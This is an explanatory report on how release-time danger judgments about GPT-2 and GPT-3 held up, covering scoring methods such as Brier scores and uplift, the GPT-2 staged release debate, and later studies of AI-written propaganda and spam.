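# How public danger judgments made at the release of language models have aged

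## What counts as a danger judgment and how to score one

A language model is a program trained on text to predict which words are likely to come next. With enough training text, it can also answer questions and write essays or computer code, and later versions can operate other software. In February 2019 the company OpenAI announced a model called GPT-2 and at first published only part of it, because it feared people might misuse the rest. Since then, the release of a notable model has usually prompted public statements about how dangerous it is. These come from the makers, academics, journalists, officials and rival firms, who often contradict one another. By December 2026 enough has happened to compare many of these statements with events.

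A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model without the developer's consent. A developer can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, or keep them and let people use the model through an API, a connection that the developer can monitor and cut off. In a staged release, the developer moves from weaker to stronger versions, or from few users to many, and watches for harm in between. Safeguards are measures against harmful use, such as training the model to refuse requests, filtering, monitoring and banning accounts. A system card is a document in which the developer describes the model's safeguards, the tests it ran and the risks it found. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools with little supervision.

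Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with tools already available, such as a search engine. A model that recites a poison recipe from a library book gives almost no uplift to someone who could borrow the book. Researchers measure uplift by giving two groups the same task, one with the model and one with only the internet. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, uses the related term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

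People who judge a model at its release are guessing about its abilities as well as its misuse. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) explains that developers can forecast how well a larger model will predict text on average, but mostly cannot forecast which skills it will have. People discovered only several months after the wide release of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that it could solve harder problems when users asked it to write out its reasoning.

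### Which statements count

A danger judgment is a dated public statement about the harm a model will or will not do, or about abilities that bear on harm. Reassurances count as much as alarms. The statement must come from a named person or company within about three months of the model's release, or of the announcement that its maker is withholding it. It must also be in the speaker's own words, because a headline writer can change "could help" to "will" and so attribute to the speaker a forecast they didn't make.

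The three-month window is somewhat arbitrary, but it gives outsiders time to try the model while most of the consequences are still unknown. The rule excludes private memos, anonymous comments and forecasts from years before, some of which may have been better than anything said at release. Any earlier or later statement used in a case is identified as such and dated.

### The grades

Researchers have graded old claims about AI before. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) proposed a scheme for classifying such claims and tried it on five well-known ones, including the plans of the 1956 Dartmouth conference.

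A danger judgment is scored first on whether harm of the kind it described occurred, then on the harm's timing, scale (how many people or incidents) and severity (how bad each incident was). On each of these, the claim is graded as borne out, partly borne out, not borne out, or impossible to score. Timing, scale and severity need separate grades because a forecaster can name the right harm and be wrong about all three. Jack Clark conceded in *Import AI 375* (2024) that this had happened with forecasts he had helped to write.

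Scoring also depends on which model caused the harm. Suppose a speaker warns that a new model will help swindlers, but swindlers start using language models only three years later, with a much better one. The warning was right about the kind of harm but wrong about the timing and the model. A single mark of "true" or "false" would hide this.

The same questions apply in reverse to reassurances. The claim "This model cannot write working malware" fails as soon as somebody shows that it can, so claims about ability are usually quicker to settle than claims about harm. But demonstrating an ability doesn't establish whether criminals will bother to use it.

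Vague wording causes most of the difficulty in scoring. Suppose someone claims, "This model will flood the internet with fake news," and two years later researchers find 500 websites full of false stories that the model wrote. Together, these sites receive one in every ten thousand visits to news pages. Two graders who both have these facts right could reasonably disagree about whether the claim was borne out on scale. One takes "flood" to mean the amount that people publish and marks the claim as borne out because of the 500 sites. The other takes it to mean the amount that people read and marks the claim as not borne out because the sites get so few visits.

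Graders of real forecasts have disagreed almost as much. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published a decade earlier, on a five-point scale from true to false. True or weakly true made up 42% of the grades in one group of volunteers and 30% in a second. Slightly more than a tenth were "cannot decide". Kurzweil had counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis repeated that figure and linked to a list of the predictions. The programmer Dan Luu went through the same list in 2022 and judged 7% correct. A commenter on Armstrong's post noted one source of disagreement, which is that a forecast of the form "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or sometimes Y, or Y at least once.

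Whoever scores a case has to state which reading of the claim they are using and base it on the speaker's surrounding words. If those words allow two readings that lead to opposite grades, the claim cannot be scored on that dimension. The same applies to "soon" and "eventually" when the surrounding words don't indicate a timeframe.

### Claims with probabilities

A few speakers give numbers, and for them there is a standard measure. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it at the US Weather Bureau for forecasts of rain. In its usual modern form the Brier score of one forecast is

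(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the speaker gave and o is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A speaker who gives a harm a probability of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not occur; one who gave 0.1 scores 0.01. If the harm does occur, the scores are 0.04 and 0.81. A speaker's overall score is the average across forecasts. Brier's original version added up the errors for rain and for no rain, and so ran from 0 to 2 where the modern one runs from 0 to 1.

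Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by misstating their beliefs. If the true chance of the harm is q and the speaker says p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The speaker cannot change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A speaker who rightly believes the chance is 10% can expect a score of 0.09 by saying so, but would worsen it to 0.58 by saying 80% to get attention.

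Saying 0% to look unworried raises the score only to 0.10. This is a real weakness for scoring danger judgments, because people are barely penalized for rounding a small risk down to zero. The score also ignores how severe the harm would be, so overlooking a wave of spam carries the same penalty as overlooking an epidemic.

A score also means little without a baseline. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the forecaster had some skill. Nobody has a comparable base rate for how often a new language model causes a given harm. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, had the same problem with older forecasts about technology and concluded that there was no clear benchmark for a good hit rate. Without one, scorers have to judge how hard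 each prediction was.

### Why a quiet outcome may prove little

A warning that a harm has a 2% chance of happening can be accurate even if the harm never happens. If ten independent harms each have a 2% chance, the probability that none of them happens is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so ten accurate warnings would most likely all look like false alarms. If each harm had a 50% chance, the probability that none happens would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

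A quiet record is therefore strong evidence against someone who thought each harm as likely as not, but almost no evidence against someone who thought each one very unlikely. It also barely supports those who said there was no risk. They were certain that all ten outcomes would be quiet, while those who thought each harm very unlikely gave that result a probability of 82%. Ten cases are too few to tell these forecasts apart, because distinguishing between forecasts of rare events takes hundreds of cases or more.

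Independence is a generous assumption here, because warnings about successive models often rest on the same belief, for instance that criminals are eager to use such tools. If that belief is wrong, all ten warnings fail together. In the extreme case, either all ten harms happen or none do. If a speaker gave each harm a 50% chance, the chance that none happen is then also 50%, the same as for a single warning.

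Most public warnings are worded with "could" or "might" and include no number. If the harm doesn't happen, such a warning is neither refuted nor confirmed, so its prediction of harm usually can't be scored. The warning's claim about the model's abilities often can be scored.

### When withholding pays

Whether a warning came true is a different matter from whether the maker was right to act on it. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm, and a simple rule follows from that. Withholding a model pays when

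probability of the harm × damage averted > cost of delay.

Suppose a release has a 2% chance of leading to $500 million of damage, a delay would prevent all of it, and the delay costs $4 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users. The expected saving is 0.02 × $500 million = $10 million, so the maker should wait. Any probability above 0.8% would justify waiting. But in 49 cases out of 50, the damage would not have happened even without the delay, and the delay will look like timidity or a publicity stunt.

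The middle term is easy to get wrong because it covers only the damage that the delay prevents. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, holding back might avert a tenth of the damage, or $50 million. The expected saving then drops to $1 million, which is less than the delay costs, so the maker should release the model even though the technology is as dangerous as in the previous example.

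A speaker can also abuse the rule by claiming very large damage. If the possible damage is $1 trillion, a probability of one in 250,000 justifies the same $4 million delay. No one can tell one in 250,000 from one in 250 million for an event that has never happened, so the answer then depends on which number the speaker picked. Makers and governments still have to decide. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because models' abilities grow fast and evidence of harm arrives slowly. Acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed.

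### Obstacles to a fair score

Some warnings are hard to score because they lead people to prevent the predicted harm. Before the year 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of software that could not handle the new date. Little broke, and some people later called the repairs an overreaction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released language models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, either the warning was wrong or the safeguards may have worked.

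Scorers can better judge whether safeguards prevented a predicted harm by looking at models that lack them. Users can strip the refusal training from open-weight models, and some developers add few precautions. If models of similar ability circulate for years without safeguards and the harm still does not appear, the safeguards probably deserve less credit. Blocked attempts and banned accounts are evidence that safeguards helped, although a blocked request does not show that the person behind it could have carried out the harm. Without either kind of evidence, scorers can't test the claim that safeguards prevented the harm or the claim that it was never going to happen.

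Misuse can also go unnoticed. Over roughly four months, researchers at the University of Zurich used language models to write 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The Reddit forum invites people to argue against one another's opinions, and its rules forbid AI-written comments. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The researchers checked each comment by hand before posting it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). In a draft quoted by iAfrica, they wrote that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI was involved.

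Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reported that the forum's moderators learned of the experiment because the researchers wrote to tell them. A hostile operator would not have sent that message. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, but the moderators did not know that an experiment was under way.

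Undetected misuse makes claims about a harm's scale or severity harder to grade than claims that the harm exists. One documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists, but scale and severity require a count, which is missing for many harms. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and serious they are remain limited. Because known cases are only a minimum, a claim about scale can fairly be graded "not borne out" only where somebody was in a position to see the harm and was looking for it.

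Hindsight also distorts scoring, by making past surprises look obvious. Bowman describes a forecasting competition from the summer of 2021 in which experienced forecasters, with access to experts and a cash incentive, predicted how well the best language models would do on two tasks in each of the next four years. The results of summer 2022 already beat the consensus forecast for 2024. The forecasters were careful and used the evidence they had, but they look much too timid to a reader in 2026. Predicting fast progress in 2021 was risky, which is easy to forget now. For Karnofsky's study, the firm Arb Research tried to correct for hindsight by rating how hard each prediction had been, from already generally known to prescient, but the raters also knew how things had turned out. A safer check is to compare each claim with what other informed people were saying in the same weeks.

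The statements still in circulation are mostly those that people enjoyed quoting, and they are probably bolder, in both directions, than what the average informed person thought at the time. Karnofsky chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they are famous for their stories and not for having been right. Arb Research searched 475 files of their non-fiction, about a third of what they wrote, and found that Asimov was right about half the time and Heinlein about 35%. An equally thorough search around the release of a language model would have to include every interview and blog post, even those that no one repeated. Luu found that poor forecasters tend to pick out a few old predictions that came true, or that sound vaguely like something that did, and use them to promote their new ones. It is therefore worth checking the original statement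 for parts its author has stopped mentioning.

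## GPT-2 (2019): spam, phishing and impersonation

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), does not contain the phrase people usually attach to the model, "too dangerous to release". The announcement came out on February 14 and described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from 8 million web pages. If a user supplied an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 continued in the same style, sometimes for a page or more. Even on topics that its training text covered heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, only about half of its attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

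### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI said it could "imagine" four malicious uses of such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating others online, mass-producing abusive or faked posts for social media, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or money. It added that there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate. It gave no dates, probabilities or estimates of how many people would be hurt. Its only general forecast was that these technologies were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper, so the public would have to become more skeptical of text online.

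Citing these concerns, OpenAI released a much smaller version and withheld the training data, the training code and the larger model's weights. It called this an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the matter. It promised to return to the question in six months.

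In May the company turned the decision into a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, give the timetable: a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's early posts counted the two smallest as 117 and 345 million.)

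### How the headlines hardened

Wired headlined its story "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", which states the danger as a fact. Other outlets then attributed that judgment to OpenAI. The Independent's February 15 article, "AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators" (Cockburn, 2019), quotes OpenAI's actual reason for holding the model back but leaves out its doubts about the decision. Gizmodo's headline was "Elon Musk-backed AI Company Claims It Made a Text Generator That's Too Dangerous ...".

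The news site Futurism presented the model as an amazing new AI that churns out coherent paragraphs. What appears to be the same story ran on the World Economic Forum's website as Robitzski (2019), *Scientists have made an AI that they think is too dangerous to release*. By November the phrase was in quotation marks, in the title of Griffin (2019), *AI deemed ‘too dangerous to release’ makes it out into the world*. The Verge went further in a headline that month, which Futurism reproduced, claiming that OpenAI itself had called the model "too dangerous to share".

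The paraphrase has some basis. OpenAI held the model back for fear of misuse, and its vice president of engineering, David Luan, told Wired that a malicious person might be able to produce high-quality fake news with it. But the headlines left out the uncertainty and presented a concern about a class of technology as a danger specific to one model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had meant journalists to understand that it wasn't completely sure GPT-2 was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. The company's representatives said they were worried about text generators in general.

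OpenAI still bears part of the blame. It briefed selected journalists in advance, on condition that they all publish at the same time, and let some of them try the full model. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that no researchers he knew of had seen it. The digital rights group EFF also criticized the arrangement and asked for education about what AI can do instead of "existential fear-mongering about vague threats". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later called the "too dangerous" headline overwrought. Commentators revived it in 2026 when comparing GPT-2 with Claude Mythos Preview.

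Since the phrase is not in OpenAI's words, it cannot count as OpenAI's danger judgment. The four imagined uses can.

### The argument over withholding

Many researchers disliked the decision, sometimes for conflicting reasons. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, objected that it would hurt students and academics with few resources while doing little to stop malicious people from copying the model.

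Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, granted that the danger was real. In a post reproduced by Zeus News, he recalled training networks in 2015 that could fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. He was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to think its model was special. He saw it as ordinary progress that any of tens of equally strong labs might make within a month or two, so he thought withholding it would achieve nothing.

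Hugh Zhang made the most developed case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, an online magazine where he was an editor. He argued that public awareness protects people from deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, but not from destructive ones, such as bombs. Stalin could erase his enemies from pictures because few people knew it was possible, whereas Photoshop did little damage because everybody knew. Zhang therefore wanted the public to see as much of GPT-2 as possible. He also thought the model was too weak to help malicious users, and pointed out that in the story OpenAI showcased, the unicorns have one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. He would have accepted a short delay with a fixed end date.

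The Gradient also published a reply by Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, titled *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). In response to the unicorn example, Zelikman argued that a forger doesn't need long, consistent stories. He worried most about astroturfing, or faking popular support. When the US communications regulator was considering repealing its net neutrality rules, somebody flooded it with comments supporting repeal, but they were recognizable as fake because they followed nearly identical templates. A language model could word each one differently. Zelikman expected a copy of GPT-2 to be online within a few months anyway, and valued the delay mainly because it made researchers and lawmakers discuss the problem while the stakes were low.

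Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai who had helped develop the methods behind such models, took a position between these. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) was sure that people would use the technology maliciously but did not know whether OpenAI should release it. He estimated that copying the model would take about 80 graphics processors for a month, or ten rented servers at $5,300 each. That comes to roughly $50,000, and he allowed for double that for trial and error. A government planning to interfere in an election could easily pay this, but a small group trying to build defenses could not. Release would bring the misuse sooner, while secrecy would leave the targets less prepared, and Howard called both outcomes bad.

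Students soon tested the claims about copying. In June Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model the same size as GPT-2 and meant to publish it. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, a week later by his own dated list of posts. Withholding the model made little difference, because it was a poor copy. Leahy's *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* (2019) compared the two on predicting the last word of a passage, where a lower score is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6 and his model 109. He doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, but he thought someone could use it as a shortcut to a better model.

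In August, two master's students at Brown University released the weights of a close equivalent to the full-size GPT-2, about three months before OpenAI released its own. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google provided. Their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most tests. They released it because they thought that many others could build one too, and that defenders needed such models to recognize machine-written text.

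### What OpenAI and its partners learned in nine months

The best evidence on whether GPT-2 could deceive people came from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University, who worked with OpenAI. They gave the model the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. Readers found the stories by the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real articles.

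These stories were hand-picked, however. Solaiman and colleagues explain that the researchers took the three or four most readable of every 20 outputs, so somebody had to look through five to seven drafts for each one used. That is little work for a propagandist who needs one good article, but it would be too much for a spammer who wants thousands of different messages.

Kreps and McCain then ran a second study, replacing the hand-picking with a script that only screened out obvious defects. Many readers who noticed errors explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. It treated the small final gain of 0.19 points as a reason to release the full model. This is a sound argument about marginal risk, since the 774-million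 version was already public, but it doesn't show that either version was harmless. Nobody tested whether readers would click on a link or send money, which is what matters for phishing.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined a different danger, that extremists could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They further trained copies of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writings, and the copies produced text consistent with each ideology. The researchers did not claim that any extremist group had used GPT-2 this way.

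OpenAI also built a detector that distinguished the full model's text from human writing with about 95% accuracy, which it considered too low to rely on alone. For example, if 100 of every 10,000 messages come from a machine and the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds, it catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 of the 9,900 human messages. About five out of six flagged messages are then human. Accuracy was lower on short texts, passing 90% only at around 70 words, and many phishing messages are shorter than that.

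Platforms already fought spam by looking at the network address a message comes from, how fast an account posts and whom it is connected to, none of which changes when a machine writes the text. Solaiman and colleagues found this somewhat reassuring and concluded that better fake text would not by itself be enough to enable major misuse.

OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organizing hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual misuse. These people seemed to understand little about machine learning, and there were fewer of them by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage had prompted the discussion. If so, the "too dangerous" headlines brought the model to the attention of the people OpenAI was worried about.

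This is reasonable evidence that amateurs were not misusing GPT-2, but it is weak evidence about governments and professional criminals, who don't plan on public forums, as OpenAI acknowledged. Also, for most of the period, only OpenAI and its partners had the full model.

### How the four uses turned out

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, reviewed the list in 2024 and said all four uses had eventually occurred. He gave no examples, so other evidence is needed that each use occurred.

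The evidence is good for phishing and other fraud. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that AI-assisted scams were well documented. The claim was therefore right about the kind of harm, although for ordinary bulk spam this grade relies on Clark's assertion.

"Impersonate others online" can mean pretending to be a particular real person or inventing a false one. The University of Zurich researchers who secretly posted on Reddit invented false people, so the claim has come true if the phrase covers both meanings. Bengio and colleagues' finding on fraud makes it likely that criminals have also impersonated real people, though some of that fraud relies on imitated voices or faked video, which a text model cannot produce.

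The third misuse OpenAI listed was abusive or faked posts. The same experiment confirms that faked posts were possible, since real readers were shown machine-written comments from invented people. The evidence for abusive posts is again mainly Clark's statement, so the claim as a whole is partly confirmed. Misleading news articles have also appeared, but how much they mattered depends on the history of political disinformation, which is covered under GPT-3.

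If OpenAI meant that the danger was close, all four claims were wrong about timing. Its words and actions support that reading. It wrote of "near-term applications" and held back this particular model, and in November Solaiman and colleagues conceded that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They conceded this within nine months of the original claims, without the hindsight available in 2024.

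The scale of the deceptive and abusive language OpenAI feared cannot be scored. "At scale" could mean that one person automates thousands of messages or that machine-written messages make up much of what people receive. One spammer would be enough to satisfy the first reading, but testing the second requires counts of a kind that Bengio and colleagues found to be limited. Severity cannot be scored either, because OpenAI did not say how bad any of these harms would be.

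Outsiders made several claims that are easier to check.

| Speaker | Claim in February 2019 | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Tens of labs could match GPT-2 in a month or two | Partly borne out | Others matched it, but a full-size public copy took six months |
| Zelikman | A copy would probably be online within a few months | Borne out | The Brown students published theirs in August |
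| Howard | A copy would cost about $50,000 to $100,000 | Borne out | The students put their computing at about $50,000 |
| Zhang | None of OpenAI's samples was good enough to misuse directly | Partly borne out | Nobody is known to have misused GPT-2 that year, but readers believed its better news stories |
| Anandkumar | Withholding would not stop malicious copying | Cannot be scored | Students copied the model easily, but OpenAI found no malicious group trying to |

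Howard also made the boldest forecast. He told The Verge, as quoted in The Gradient, that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter". This has not happened. Clark wrote in 2024 that "the internet still has integrity". Such prose could also be filtered in the Zurich experiment, where Reddit's spam filters hid most of the accounts.

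### The use that OpenAI did not list

Clark thinks the most disruptive use of language models has probably been one missing from the list, producing low-grade text that people publish to make money. The publisher doesn't need to deceive or hate anyone to profit. Suppose a web page earns $5 in advertising over its lifetime. Nobody would pay a writer $20 to fill it, but if a model fills it for a cent, the page makes a profit of $4.99, and the publisher has reason to put out as many such pages as possible.

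OpenAI may have missed this harm because its staff were asking what malicious people would do, and the harm comes from ordinary commerce. They came closer in the November report, where Solaiman and colleagues named "tools for webspam" as something a moderately skilled attacker might build. Clark offers no measurements, so his ranking of this use above the other four is an informed impression.

### Testing Clark's verdict on his own forecast

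Clark says that the malicious uses mostly arrived with "significantly better AI systems that came out far later", and were less significant than he and his colleagues had expected. The 2019 monitoring is consistent with his account as it applies to GPT-2 itself. OpenAI gave a plausible reason at the time, that attackers would become more interested once the text was more reliable and coherent. In November 2019 it was still hard to generate convincing template messages with a model without a person checking them.

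He says he and his colleagues got the timing wrong because they had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do. They pictured attackers as skilled as themselves, and very few of those exist. Misuse spread only when products like ChatGPT let anyone type a request in plain language.

Clark's criticism is too harsh on the team as a whole. Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, sorted attackers into three levels, starting with people of little skill who might only be curious. They predicted that somebody would eventually offer text generation through a simple public interface, which unskilled people could then misuse. They called this a substantial threat and said they could not tell when it would come. So by November 2019 OpenAI had described the mechanism that Clark later blamed it for overlooking. His criticism better fits the February announcement, which lists uses without discussing who would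 be capable of them.

Clark also regrets the lack of experiments. OpenAI could cite a study of fake news but nothing comparable for impersonation, and he thinks this made its warnings harder to trust. The record supports him, since the Cornell and Middlebury studies both concerned news and propaganda. OpenAI had published no test on human subjects for scams and fraud, the uses best documented by 2026.

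He also argues that withholding the model encouraged people to copy it. He names OpenGPT-2, Grover and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce, and suspects that fewer such models would have appeared if OpenAI had published its own. This is convincing for OpenGPT-2, since Gokaslan and colleagues wrote that they were replicating the model because OpenAI had not released it. It is doubtful for the other two, because Grover's makers wanted to study and detect fake news, Salesforce wanted text that users could steer more precisely, and on Lipton's account the whole field was already heading that way.

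Even if Clark is right, having more copies doesn't necessarily mean that more people have access. Publishing the full model in February would have made it available to everyone at once. Because OpenAI withheld it, the public had no full-size equivalent until August. One person who had tried to make one decided not to release it.

Clark argues last that nobody can control a technology that gets so much cheaper so quickly. He compares an estimated $50,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019 with about $250 in 2024, and doubles both figures to be careful. Either way, the cost fell by a factor of 200. The $50,000 figure is solid, since Howard and the Brown students arrived at much the same number. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, gives an even lower cost of around $20 for a model of the "GPT-2 class", but does not say how large that model is.

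That conclusion holds for permanent control, which OpenAI never attempted. A 200-fold fall in five years halves the price about every eight months, so over the nine months of the staged release it would have dropped from $50,000 to roughly $23,000, still more than most amateurs would spend. The delay became largely pointless in August because two students had free computing from Google, and falling prices had little to do with it. That month, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the staged release had not been very useful for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent for later ones.

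This experience has made Clark wary of strict rules, such as licenses for developing AI, that are based on confident predictions of future harm, because governments rarely give back powers once they have them. He still supports one recommendation from the 2019 announcement, that governments should systematically measure how AI spreads and how it affects society. If they had done so for fraud and spam, it might now be possible to judge the scale of the harms in OpenAI's four warnings.

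## GPT-3 (2020): automated propaganda

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Users could steer it by typing a few examples, whereas GPT-2 had needed hours of further training. OpenAI had warned in 2019 that such models would make disinformation cheaper to produce. Researchers now asked whether a machine could do work that had occupied hundreds of people in Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election.

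### What OpenAI expected

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a section on misuse. It lists misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent student essays and pretexting, in which a swindler invents a story to win someone's trust. Many of these activities need people who can write well, and a model might remove that need.

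To find out how good the writing was, the researchers took 25 headlines from the website Newser and had GPT-3 write an article of about 200 words for each. A program selected the outputs, so nobody could pick the best. About 80 Americans then judged whether a person or a machine had written each article. Not counting "I don't know" answers, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right 86% of the time with articles from a deliberately bad model. For articles of about 500 words, the figures were 52% and 88%. Brown and colleagues called GPT-3's ability to write several convincing paragraphs "a concerning milestone". But the experiment tested only whether people could spot machine-written articles, not whether they would believe them or finish reading them.

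In the paper, OpenAI judged the threat from people of low or middling skill "not immediate", although more reliable models could change that. It had been monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation, malware and fraud, and had seen few experiments and no successful use since the burst of discussion about GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI also asked professional threat analysts about state-backed groups, which such monitoring misses. The analysts had noticed no difference in these groups' operations since GPT-2, and thought language models might not be worth a large investment. A bot that writes sensibly 99% of the time still needs a person to catch the other 1%, which limits how far an operation can grow. The researchers suspected that models would eventually become consistent and steerable enough to interest malicious groups more.

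OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's full weights, but it released GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Selling access would help pay for the company's research. The model was so large that few organizations except big companies could have run it. And the company could respond to misuse by withdrawing access. OpenAI admitted a limited group of users at first, reviewed applications before they went live, and promised to cut off anyone using the model for harassment, spam, radicalization or astroturfing.

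That choice complicates the scoring, because in the early years a propagandist who wanted GPT-3 had to get past OpenAI's reviewers.

### Later assessments by outsiders

Three well-known outside assessments came after the three-month window, so this report counts them as later assessments. McGuffie and Newhouse published the first, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, on September 16, 2020, five days after the window closed. The paper reported tests at the Middlebury Institute, whose researchers had earlier studied GPT-2. Training GPT-2 on the manifestos of mass shooters had taken 10 to 12 hours, and afterwards the model could write only in that style, whereas GPT-3 needed only a few sample lines. GPT-3 gave neutral, factual answers when the researchers asked plainly about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but replied as a believer would after they supplied three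 slanted questions and answers. It also produced extremist forum threads with several invented participants, and wrote understandable but less grammatical Russian.

McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong, but worried about copycat models without safeguards, which they thought extremists would be "likely" to use successfully. They did not test GPT-3's text on readers, and recommended that someone do so. They also thought the propaganda might fail because extremists already distrust outsiders and might come to suspect machine-written posts too.

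In May 2021, almost a year after the API opened, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Truth, Lies, and Automation*, the most detailed of the three. OpenAI gave the researchers free access to GPT-3, and they tried it on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns. GPT-3 excelled at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help. It did reasonably well at rewriting news articles to fit a political slant, though the researchers called that test small. They used five Associated Press stories, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021), and the slanted versions scored lower for authenticity than the originals. GPT-3 easily imitated QAnon's style, but the researchers could not tell how potential followers would react. A person working with the model needed only minutes to produce messages aimed at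 particular religious or racial groups.

The sixth task was persuasion. The researchers surveyed more than a thousand people (press accounts of the exact number differ) on whether the United States should withdraw from Afghanistan and impose sanctions on China. Respondents found GPT-3's statements at least somewhat convincing 63% of the time, according to IFLScience's *AI Writes False News Remarkably Well With Little Human Input*. After reading five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, twice as many respondents opposed the sanctions. A doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20%, which would leave opponents in the minority, or from 40% to 80%, which would make them the majority.

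CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help human propagandists but not replace all of them. According to its report, as quoted in Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), no existing system could replace the entire Internet Research Agency, the Russian organization behind the 2016 campaign. CSET claimed to have shown only the "plausibility—but not inevitability" of a future in which automated deception spreads across the internet.

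*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, March 2021) asked more broadly whether language models could be too big. It raised the environmental impact and financial cost of training them, the prejudices they absorb when developers train them on text from all over the web, and the risk that the pursuit of larger models would crowd out other research. It also warned that people read meaning into fluent text, a tendency that propagandists and extremist recruiters could exploit.

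### What OpenAI met instead

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reviewed almost two years of the API. The company had built its rules and monitoring around the dangers that research had suggested, such as misleading political content from GPT-3. By then it had stopped hundreds of people from misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. These included misuses that OpenAI had ranked lower in its early assessments, such as spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

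The medical spam fits Jack Clark's later remark that OpenAI had overlooked people who publish bad text for money. The GPT-3 paper lists spam as a possible harm, so the problem was not a complete surprise, but that does not mean OpenAI had prepared for it.

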